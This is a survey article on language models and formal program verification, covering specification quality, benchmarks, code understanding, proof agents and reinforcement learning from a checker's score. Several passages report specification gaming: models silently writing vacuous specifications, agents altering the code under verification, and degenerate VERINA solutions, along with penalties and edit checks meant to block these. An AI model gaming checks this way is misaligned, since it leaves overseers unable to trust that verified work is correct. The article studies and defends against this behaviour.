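A specification is vacuous if every program meets it, either because no input satisfies the precondition or because every output satisfies the postcondition. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from mathematics. A model asked to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is provable because its assumption is impossible. The example comes from *FaithformBench* (2026), which found high rates of such silent corrections in all the models it tested that had special training in formalisation, and much lower rates in general-purpose models.

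A solver can test for the first kind of vacuity by looking for an input that satisfies the precondition, and for the second by looking for an output that violates the postcondition. Both checks take little compute, but they miss most weak specifications. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 model-written specifications for Rust functions, all accepted by Verus together with the code. Only 104 were vacuous, but 1,672 (23.6%) failed on at least one example of a valid or invalid input or output. One specification for finding the shortest list in a collection required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be in the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would have allowed [9].

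*VerusEval* also compared each specification with a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. Some of the rest may still be correct, because many failed only the comparison, and a solver may fail to prove that two equivalent specifications agree. Examples alone were not enough to judge a specification, as Verus proved equivalence to the reference for 63.2% of the specifications that passed every available example.

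*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a stronger check that needs neither examples nor a reference. A model must prove that, for every valid input, at least one output meets the specification and any two outputs that meet it are equal. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" fails because both the empty list and 1, 2, 3 satisfy it. The check finds missing conditions but not wrong ones, so "the output is the empty list" passes because it describes exactly one output. A legitimate specification can also fail if it allows several outputs, for example when sorting people by surname leaves the order of two Smiths open.

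### Reading by people

All these checks need something to compare the specification with, and ultimately a person has to decide whether the specification describes the intended behaviour. Reading it is usually easier than reading the code and the proof. For example, the complete specification of a sort takes two lines, whichever algorithm the program uses. But human judgement takes effort and is also imperfect. Automatic screening picked out 61 of the 762 reference specifications in *VerusEval*, and reviewers found probable defects in 36 of them. One of the 36 lacked a condition. After it was restored, 10 of the 11 model-written specifications that had failed against that reference were equivalent to the corrected version.

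Having a language model read the specification is cheaper, but the model misses many errors. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

### Why success rates differ so much

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to specify 164 small Python tasks in Rocq, given each task's description and a correct program. Each specification had to accept an average of about 756 correct input-output pairs and reject 10 wrong ones produced by deliberately altered programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove in Rocq that the specification accepted each correct pair.

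| Model | Valid Rocq | Passed all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |

These scores are low partly because the proofs are difficult. When Yang and colleagues ran the test on correct pairs with specifications written by human experts, only 30.5% passed, because Gemini could not complete the proofs for the rest. Gemini's own specifications scored almost as high. The study therefore ranks the models but cannot show how many of their specifications were wrong.

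No specification that accepted all the correct pairs was found to accept a wrong one. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of tests and the simplicity of the tasks. However, Gemini first judged informally whether a specification accepted a wrong output, and attempted a proof only when it thought the specification did. If it wrongly judged that a specification rejected the output, the weakness would have gone undetected.

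Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, report much higher scores on 49 C programs, using Frama-C. They asked whether models should define new mathematical functions inside a specification. The result of a program that adds up a number's decimal digits, for instance, is hard to state without first defining "digit sum" recursively. They tested six models with four sets of permitted constructs, ran each combination five times, and counted a program as verified if any run succeeded. When the system repaired specifications by deleting the parts that failed, allowing every construct raised the average from 31.8 to 37 verified programs. When a model rewrote the failed parts instead, the average rose from 37.4 to 39.4. These averages exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often did not follow the instructions. With rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 47 or 48 verified programs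 under all four sets of constructs.

Chen and colleagues measured whether the code verified, not whether the specification matched anyone's intent. They extended the code that calls each function so that a specification had to be strong enough to prove facts about the caller, which rules out the most trivial specifications. But some settings let the model add axioms, which Frama-C assumes without proof, and contradictory axioms would make any program verify.

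### Specifications in natural language

A model can also judge a program directly against a specification written in ordinary language. In the study of contest programs, Wang and colleagues tried HoarePrompt, in which the model describes the state at successive points in the program and then decides whether the program meets the requirement. With this method, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones in a subset of 557. This made the informal method far more useful for separating correct programs from wrong ones than the model's formal specifications, which had accepted only 25% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones in the full set.

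*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) applies the idea to memory safety in C with a system called NLForge. The system starts with functions that call no others and works up to their callers. For each function, a model writes a summary with entries such as "p must not have been previously freed". When the model reaches a caller, it uses the summaries of the called functions instead of their full code, checks that the caller meets the conditions, and decides which conditions to pass further up. Modular proofs usually have this structure, but here the model's judgement replaces the solver.

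On 2,786 verification tasks from SV-COMP 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 of the 1,266 violations and raised false alarms on 354 of the 1,520 safe cases. (Li and Song define a "positive" as a program that satisfies the property, but their scoring and discussion only make sense if a positive is a violation.) CPAchecker gave no wrong answers but left 247 cases undecided. Under the competition's point values, without its category weighting, CPAchecker would score 3,904, while Sonnet would score −2,198, mostly because of its false alarms.

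This approach gives up soundness. If NLForge's model overlooks a condition, no proof checker catches the error, and every caller further up the call chain may rely on the faulty summary. Li and Song accept that the system cannot serve as a sound verifier on its own, and recommend it for finding bugs and deciding which code to examine first. NLForge also avoids the hardest part of the specification problem. Memory safety is a general property, so the model never has to infer what the program is for.

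### Sixteen bug fixes

In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted that a couple of short prompts had produced 16 bug fixes. He had asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. According to Tolmach and Klaus, some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others objected that nobody knew what such proofs verified.

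Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which does formal verification for clients. They accept that the bugs were real and think the method is excellent for finding more, because formalising code forces a person or a model to spell out assumptions. But they deny that the method shows the code is correct. The model writes the Lean version of the program, the specification and the proof, and Lean checks only the proof. The Lean version may leave out an error path in the real code, and the specification may be weak or vacuous.

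In one benchmark test, Claude had to model Etcd, a database that uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification in the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications from leading models in that benchmark scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

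The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a bug and a proof need different evidence. Anyone can confirm a suspected bug by reproducing it in the real program, even if the Lean version that led to it was inaccurate. A proof of correctness can't be independently confirmed this way, so every inaccuracy in the Lean version weakens it. The 16 fixes show that the method finds bugs, but not how many remain. By Tolmach and Klaus's account, Cherny's post claimed only the fixes, so their reply applies mainly to readers who inferred more.

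To address the gap between the code and its Lean version, they recommend translating by fixed rules, as Charon and Aeneas do, or at least testing the Lean version against the program, as Andrews and Zhang's agents did. Neither method helps people choose the specification. For a queue shared between threads, somebody must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations are indivisible. Klaus and colleagues report that in the work on Plonky3, people still made such decisions while the AI provers worked on the proofs.

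## How well language models represent what code does

Writing a specification and finding a loop invariant both depend on working out what code does, however it is written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, asked in 2000 how to build this ability into a machine. Researchers now measure how much of it language models have learned from training. The results depend heavily on the test, and a model that predicts a program's output well may still be poor at proving anything about the program.

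### A sensory modality for code

Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, proposed giving an AI a sense for code, comparable to the sight that the visual cortex gives people. A human programmer reads line by line, works out what each line should do and builds up an argument about the whole. In all but the smallest programs, the programmer soon loses track and reasons about what the code is supposed to do instead of the code itself. An AI with a "codic cortex" would notice features of the code directly. It might notice, for example, that a line follows a pointer without checking that it points to anything, or that every pointer reaching the line is certain to be valid. Yudkowsky suggested running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of its effect.

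Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, added a test for such a sense, by analogy with colour vision. The eye's three kinds of colour receptor are too few to distinguish all five to seven independent ways in which natural surfaces vary in reflecting light. They are just enough to correct for natural lighting, which varies in only three ways, so a surface looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense should pick out what stays the same when appearances change. For code, he asked which features an AI must extract to see the recursive and iterative Fibonacci programs as "the same piece of code".

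Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The two programs might look like this:

```
fib(n):                          // recursive
    if n < 2 then return n
    return fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2)

a := 0; b := 1; i := 0;          // iterative
while i < n do
    a, b := b, a + b;            // both change at once
    i := i + 1;
return a
```

For n ≥ 0, a loop invariant connects them: a = fib(i) ∧ b = fib(i + 1) ∧ i ≤ n. It is true at the start because fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. Each pass moves fib(i + 1) into a and puts fib(i) + fib(i + 1), which is fib(i + 2), into b. When the loop ends, i = n, so the program returns fib(n). For this pair, the feature Yudkowsky wanted an AI to perceive is also the fact a verifier needs.

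The two programs compute the same function, but it is hard to call them the same algorithm. For n = 30, the loop makes 30 passes and the recursive version makes 2,692,537 calls, which would be the main consideration for someone choosing between them.

No algorithm can recognise every program that computes the Fibonacci numbers, by Rice's theorem. Yudkowsky did not ask for one, and warned that a sense for code that worked equally well on all possible programs would probably extract the wrong information. In human vision, only the first layer of the retina can handle any pattern of light. The rest of the visual system relies on patterns that occur in nature, and a sense for code would likewise rely on the kinds of program that people write.

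*Sensory modality for code*, a LessWrong post, tried to design such a modality. It started from a vision system for robot football, which reduces a camera image to the positions of the ball and the robots and discards details such as texture. For code, the post suggested replacing each group of commands with a black box, labelled with what the group does and what it connects to, and then grouping the boxes in the same way. Short descriptions of code are easy to produce, but the post did not find a way to separate what code does from how it is written so that an AI could in principle rewrite the program from the labels alone.

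The three-line swap program shows why that is hard. Its natural label is "exchanges X and Y", which also fits the usual version with a spare variable. But if X and Y are two names for one memory cell, the usual version leaves the cell unchanged, while the three-line version sets it to 0. The choice between adding and copying, which seems to be only a matter of form, changes the result under aliasing. Adding the condition that X and Y are different cells repairs the label and makes it a specification with a precondition. The post suggests checking whether changing a choice that seems arbitrary locally would cause problems elsewhere, but it doesn't develop the design further.

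### Predicting what a program will do

Today's language models have no component designed specifically for understanding code, so researchers infer from tests what the models represent. In the most direct test, a model must predict a program's output for a given input without running any code. CRUXEval (2024) tested this with 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each, and also tested whether models could find an input that would produce a given output.

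Meta's Code World Model (2025) was trained on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of programs running. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), adding Python traces to the training of an 8-billion-parameter version raised its score on CRUXEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software projects, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Learning to trace programs therefore did not measurably improve the model's ability to fix them, at least at this small size.

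The 2026 study used 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. Each case had four questions. Two asked for the final output, one for an input that gives a short run and one for an input that gives a longer run. The other two asked for the values of several variables during the longer run, one at a point inside a loop and one just after the loop ends. The models could not use tools.

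| Model | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The first four rows give results with high reasoning effort, which made a very large difference. The models evidently need to work through code at length to predict reliably what it does when run, whatever they represent after reading it once.

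State scores are not quite comparable with output scores, because questions about state require a model to get several values right at once and put them in a set format. Longer runs also differ in the branches they take and the size of their numbers, so length alone may not explain the drop. The hardest cases came from one routine in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The best model correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about that routine, and the others got none right.

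A correct answer does not show how the model reached it. One program in the study goes through a string of zeros and ones, adding a number to a running total for each character. For the string 01 repeated 501 times, the right answer is 251,502. A model could simulate all 1,002 passes, or it could notice that the program adds 2 on every even pass and 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000 on the odd ones, and calculate 501·2 + 250,500. The shortcut amounts to an invariant, which is much closer to what a proof needs than the simulation is. In a small pilot on 12 difficult programs, the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or efficiency when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct invariant as a hint.

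### Judging and proving equivalence

Asking a model whether two programs always give the same result comes closer to Yudkowsky's test. *EquiBench* (2025) tested this with pairs of programs in four languages. Guessing would score 50%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0% overall. In the two hardest of the six categories, the best scores were 62.3% and 68.8%. Models tended to call equivalent programs different when one was a heavily transformed version of the other, a mistake that a sense for code should prevent. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply on programs that people had written in C++, Java and Python, and recommends work on reducing the models' reliance on superficial similarity.

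Models judging termination had already passed a milder test that changed only the names in a program. For a harder test, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) invented two small imperative languages in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*. One uses unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations. The other also reverses the conditions of branches and loops, so a model that assumes the usual meanings will misread them. The test contains 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each language. All five models gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the tasks, but a program that always answered "equivalent" would score 100%.

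In the more informative part of the experiment, models wrote proofs. The proof format extends Hoare triples to pairs of programs, with preconditions and postconditions that relate the two programs' states. A checker tests each claim with a solver and confirms that the claims fit together. Without feedback, between 36% and 94% of a model's proofs passed the checker. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest rate even though it correctly predicted the outputs of both programs for over 90% of the pairs, so being able to follow a single run is evidently not enough to prove something about all runs.

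In one example, two programs draw a row of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For each pixel, an inner loop starts with x and y at 0 and keeps updating them. The original program resets x and y after finishing a pixel if another one follows, whereas the optimised program resets them when it starts the next pixel. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but it claimed in its explanation that x and y agree every time the outer loop is about to begin a pass. This is false between pixels, where in one run x is 0 in the original program and still 5 in the optimised one. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it gave a correct relation with separate cases for before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last.

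Feedback from the checker raised the overall acceptance rate from 56.4% to 80%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 both exceeded 97%. However, the acceptance rate doesn't show how much of a proof a model derived itself, because a model could state a claim about part of a program and leave the solver to confirm it. On 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna succeeded, such claims covered about 7% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's. When Wang and colleagues had the models check claims themselves, the models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver could refute.

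*OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) reports far worse results. It pairs two Lean programs for each of 200 integer sequences. An automated search found one program, which doesn't resemble code a person would write, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other from a description of the sequence. The programs are functional rather than imperative, but they pose some of the same difficulties. In Lean, for example, 0 − 1 is 0 for natural numbers and −1 for integers, so a proof has to track which kind of number each expression uses.

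DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of its own programs equivalent to their partners, and the other five models each proved at most 3 of the 200. Lean's standard automation could prove 21 of the equivalences with a single line, including 13 that no model proved. Lin and Chen conclude that models can write correct code without being able to reason about it.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Each model had to write a complete Lean proof without running Lean, so one misremembered command was enough to make the proof fail. Lin and Chen chose this rule because DeepSeek had also written the programs without feedback. But a short program is much easier to get right without feedback than a long proof, and some of their own reference proofs run to hundreds of lines. They also did not test the strongest closed models. Feedback helped a lot in the experiment with invented languages, so some of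 these failures probably came from trouble with Lean rather than with the programs.

### Reading program state from a network

All these tests evaluate a model by its answers. Researchers can also look for information inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the value of a variable, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the activity contains information about that fact.

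*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The paper's version has an 8-by-8 grid, no loops or branches, and five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

In one experiment, a language model with 350 million parameters was trained on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. Each training text consisted of five random starting grids, the five final grids that the program produced from them, and then the program itself. The model learned only to predict the next symbol, so it never saw the grid partway through a run. By the end of training, it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of starting and final grids.

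Jin and Rinard then recorded the network's activity after each command it wrote, and ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot really was. They trained probes on this activity to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The simplest probe scored 63.2% on a combined measure of accuracy, and the most complex scored 82.3%. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of the network's programs that were correct rose closely together.

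A probe might also succeed because it has learned to run the commands itself, using activity that contains only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far. To test for this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. They reran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activity. If the activity contained only the grid and the commands, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones.

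| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so Jin and Rinard conclude that the network itself represents the robot's state. The evidence is good, but the control is not perfectly matched. With the original meanings, the two marker commands affect neither the robot's position nor its direction. When all the commands change, four of the five turn the robot and the other moves it, so the state changes more often and may be harder to predict. Exchanging left and right avoids this problem, and accuracy still drops by 1.7 to 5.9 points, but the exchange mostly produces a mirror image of the original path, which a probe can easily work out from the original state.

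The experiment also provides no evidence about loops, because its language has none. A network that tracks the robot's position after each command represents one state in one run. A model could do this well and still be unable to find an invariant, which describes every state that a loop can reach.

### Does verification need this understanding?

Guess and check filters out wrong invariants even when the prover doesn't understand the program, but understanding it can save enough time to make a proof feasible. The number of possible invariants is unlimited, and a rejection may give little idea of what to try next. A failed attempt also leaves it unclear whether the theorem is false or the prover has not yet found the proof.

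Category Labs develops the software for a blockchain called Monad. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions shortly before executing them, so they accept each transaction based on an account balance that is a few blocks out of date. If the sender has since spent the money, the sender cannot pay the fee, the block's execution aborts and the chain halts. To prevent this, Monad reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. In July 2025, Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that, in a model of this design, the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

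The work exposed a bug in the draft design. After each transaction, the rules checked only the sender's balance, but a transaction sent by Bob could run code that emptied Alice's account. In June 2026, Category Labs had Claude Opus 4.8 review the old draft. The model missed this bug but found a subtler one that the proof had also exposed.

Another draft let users change the size of their reserve after a delay. If a user increased it, the rules temporarily accepted transactions that could not pay their fees. Category Labs tried several models on this bug.

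| Model | Review of the draft | With formal work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | not tried | found it when asked for a counterexample, after proving its own design |
| GPT-5.4 | found it | not tried |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | missed it | found it while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | missed it and reported false bugs | found it by reading a proof about a different design |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | found it | not tried |

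A third bug was in the C++ code rather than the design, and had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated reviews. When Category Labs gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. It found the bug only when asked for a counterexample to the specification. Category Labs reports that agents often spend days trying to prove a false property, but find a counterexample at once when asked for one. Its engineers now write the specification, have a model look for counterexamples, fix the design and repeat. They attempt a proof only after that.

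A proof about C++ code also exposed undefined behaviour that Opus 4.8 had missed, even with a hint to look for it. The code read two 32-byte arrays through a pointer to the first, which C++ does not allow even though the arrays were adjacent in memory. When compiled with optimisation, a small program with a similar fault returned 123 for a memory cell that by then contained 0.

Category Labs considers its sample too small for firm conclusions, and the newer models may have been trained on earlier discussions of some of the bugs. The comparison also favours proof, because most of the trials tested whether review would find bugs that formal work had already found. A fair test would include bugs found by review in code that nobody had tried to prove. Opus 4.8 found one such bug by accident, unrelated to the undefined behaviour it was looking for.

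Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules a program should follow. Such bugs rarely cause a crash or other failure that automated tools can detect, so fuzzing usually misses them. The fee bugs in Monad's design are logic bugs, since the software would have followed its own faulty rules exactly.

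This is a reason not to assume that more elaborate methods find more bugs, but it doesn't contradict the more modest lesson from Monad. Asking a model to find a case that breaks one stated rule is also a simple method, and it worked there after open-ended review and a request for a proof sketch had both failed. The hard part is writing the rule, because someone has to understand what the code is for.

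Neither result shows how many bugs remain after a search. Category Labs cites a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If one search finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 5 bugs appear in both, the estimated total is 20·15/5 = 60, of which the two searches have found 30. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two language models probably find many of the same easy bugs, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

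## How AI agents build and repair proofs

A language model working as an agent starts with the specification, any existing code and the lemmas already proved in the project. It plans which intermediate facts the proof needs, writes them as annotations or proof steps, and runs a checker. If the checker rejects the attempt, the agent must read the errors, work out whether the fault is in the proof, the invariant or the code, fix that part and run the checker again.

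### A failed attempt and its repair

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate such tasks with a program that searches an array a of length n for the number x. In simplified notation, it runs:

```
i := 0;
while i < n do
    if a[i] = x then return i;
    i := i + 1;
return i
```

The program should return the first position of x, counting from 0, or n if x is absent. The postcondition requires that 0 ≤ i ≤ n, that a[i] = x if i < n, and that no element before position i equals x.

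Suppose an agent has to supply the invariants and tries only 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The verifier can prove the first two parts of the postcondition, but it reports that the third may fail at each return. The invariant is too weak because it allows a state that no run reaches, in which a = [3, 3], x = 3 and i = 1. From that state the program would return 1, although x also occurs at position 0.

The agent therefore adds a second invariant, that no element before position i equals x. This is true at the start because nothing comes before position 0. If a pass does not return, a[i] differs from x, so the invariant is still true after i increases by 1. Both returns now satisfy the third part, and the program verifies.

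If the last line of the loop were i := i + 2, the verifier would report that a pass can break the new invariant. Weakening the invariant would be the wrong repair, because the bug is in the code. For the array 5, 3 and x = 3, the program skips position 1 and returns 2, meaning that x is absent. The error message does not show whether the invariant or the code is at fault, but running the program on this array does. Ma and colleagues let their agents run code as well as verify it.

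An agent can also try many times to prove a theorem that is false. SPDDwL, the system presented in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026), stops patching a proof after a set number of failures. It then compares the theorem, the function and the data types with the original requirement, and regenerates whatever deviates from it.

Finally, an agent may get a proof accepted by changing the program it was supposed to verify. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a system that rejects any edit that alters the program's logic. The system also deletes unnecessary invariants and retrieves general proof strategies for the model. These measures raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's success rate from 70% to 86% on DafnyBench, a set of more than 750 Dafny programs with the proof hints removed. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced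 the test, reported a best rate of 68%.

### Solver errors and proof states

According to *AxDafny* (2026), when Dafny cannot prove an obligation, it reports the location and kind of failure, and sometimes a counterexample. But if the solver runs out of time, the agent learns very little. A proof assistant such as Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved and which facts are available. For the failed attempt on the search program, Lean would list 0 ≤ i ≤ n, i < n and a[i] = x as known, and "no element before i equals x" as the goal. The agent can see from this that it has no fact about the earlier elements. However, it has to write out many steps that a solver would have found by itself.

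Fang and Xiong compared the two approaches on one project, an interpreter for 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor. The interpreter simulates the processor so that RISC-V machine code can run on another computer. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 received the requirements and worked without human help. In under 30 minutes it produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, of which 922 were specifications and proofs. A translation tool turned the verified functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unverified lines for input, output and similar tasks.

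Functions in Rocq cannot change stored values, so the agent represented the processor's whole state as a record and each instruction as a function from an old state to a new one. This avoids some mistakes about the order of updates. For example, the instruction JALR jumps to an address computed from a register and stores a return address in a register, which may be the same one. If it is, imperative code that stored the return address first would compute the jump from the wrong value. The Rocq function computes both addresses from the old state. The agent proved that JALR computes the right results and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

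With Dafny, the agent wrote 2,070 lines in 30 minutes but did not finish the verification. The solver kept timing out, and the agent tried one reformulation after another without learning why. Fang and Xiong conclude that proof assistants suit agents better. One run with each tool is weak evidence for this, and agents have done very well with Verus, which also relies on a solver. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of 849 proof tasks from Rust systems that people had verified with Verus.

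The proofs about the interpreter also leave much unverified. The agent wrote the specifications, and nobody reviewed them during development. Fang and Xiong assume that the translation to C++ is correct, although it replaces Rocq's unlimited integers with 64-bit ones. The finished program ran for 12 hours of fuzzing without crashing or hanging and passed 265 tests, but a language model wrote those tests too.

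### Developing code, invariants and proofs together

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) combines a solver with a proof assistant. It uses Velvet, a language for writing imperative programs inside Lean. A model writes the code and its invariants, Velvet derives the verification conditions, and the solver cvc5 proves as many as it can. Each remaining condition becomes a separate Lean theorem with its own prover agent, and the agents work in parallel.

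A prover agent that considers its theorem unprovable can request a change to the program. If the available facts are too weak, the program needs a stronger invariant. If the conclusion is false, the program needs a weaker invariant or different code. Every invariant has a name, and the conditions derived from it have matching names, so after a change the system can find old proofs that may still apply and try to reuse them.

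One of their programs adds up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. GPT-5 found the invariant

15·s = i·(2i − 1)·(2i + 1)·(12i² − 7),

where s is the sum after i passes. For i = 2, s is 1 + 81 = 82, and both sides are 1,230. The solver handled the loop, but the model had to prove in Lean that this formula agrees with the one in the specification. That is school algebra, yet the proof took 82 lines, probably because the program uses natural numbers, for which subtraction in Lean stops at 0.

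Gloeckle and colleagues tested WybeCoder on imperative versions of *VERINA* (2025) and *CLEVER* (2025), two sets of small programming tasks in Lean. They also tried a simpler design, in which one agent writes the whole file and revises it after each round of errors. It had up to 16 independent attempts of 32 rounds each, while the parallel design had up to 128 agents with 8 rounds each.

| Model | VERINA, single agent | VERINA, parallel provers | CLEVER, single agent | CLEVER, parallel provers |
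|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The simpler design did better with every model except Gemini 3 Pro. *VeruSAGE-Bench* also found that the best design depends on the model. Its "hands-on" agent, which directs the model more closely, raised o4-mini's success rate from 17% to 41% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. Gloeckle and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of model calls, it was best to abandon an attempt and start afresh after roughly 6 to 16 rounds.

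The VERINA scores include about a dozen problems that the models solved by proving that no program could meet the specification. Many VERINA specifications contain a function that computes the answer, so a model can return that function's result and prove the program correct in one step. The scores exclude such solutions, which are imperative in name only. In an early test, GPT-5 with parallel provers scored 75.1%, but its score fell to 51.9% once a second model rejected these solutions.

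Sorting algorithms were close to the limit of what the system could do. It verified insertion sort and selection sort without help. For heapsort, people first had to divide the algorithm into three routines and specify each one. Claude Opus 4.5 then used 357 prover agents to complete the proof. With the same help, the system verified two of the three routines for each of quicksort and mergesort.

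### Training on the checker's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. A checker can supply the score automatically. Ma and colleagues trained models this way, comparing several attempts at each problem. If the score is only pass or fail and every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

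They therefore gave partial credit for the share of obligations proved, weighted by kind. When a model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety conditions, such as staying inside an array, have weight 0.5. For a problem with just three postconditions and one safety condition, a program that fails one postcondition scores

(1·⅔ + 0.5·1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.78.

The system counts the obligations before the attempt, so a model cannot raise its score by adding trivial invariants such as "true".

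A complete proof earns 2 extra points. The penalty is 1 point for altering the specification and 3 for assuming a claim instead of proving it. A proof that relies on such an assumption scores at most −2, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

The largest model, a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, achieved these success rates on DafnyBench programs held out of training:

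| Training | Annotations only | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating finished proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail score | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Imitating finished proofs made the model worse, presumably because they do not show how to recover from an error. Partial credit helped most when the model had to write both code and proof. In that task, a copy of the model trained only to write annotations also tried to complete each proof. Without its help, the final score was 88.7%.

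These figures are slightly inflated, because Ma and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the same held-out programs. But the model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on Rust programs for the Verus verifier, although its training included neither Rust nor Verus.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6% on code and proof and 95.4% on annotations only. The trained model nearly matched it on code and proof but was 19 points behind on annotations only. A likely reason is that a model that writes its own code can choose a version that is easy to prove.

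In another experiment, the model had to fix a bug in a real Python project and write a small verified program that captured the intended behaviour. After training, 88.1% of the small programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's tests. The proof covers only the small program, so the fix itself can still be wrong.

### What a score on CLEVER measures

In the original version of CLEVER, a model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by people. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the first evaluation, with a limit of 600 seconds, the best systems completed 1 of the 161 problems.

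Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with newer agents. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems, which suggests CLEVER is still hard. But when the agents argued that some references were wrong, Sosso and colleagues checked and found probable errors in 80 of the 161. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

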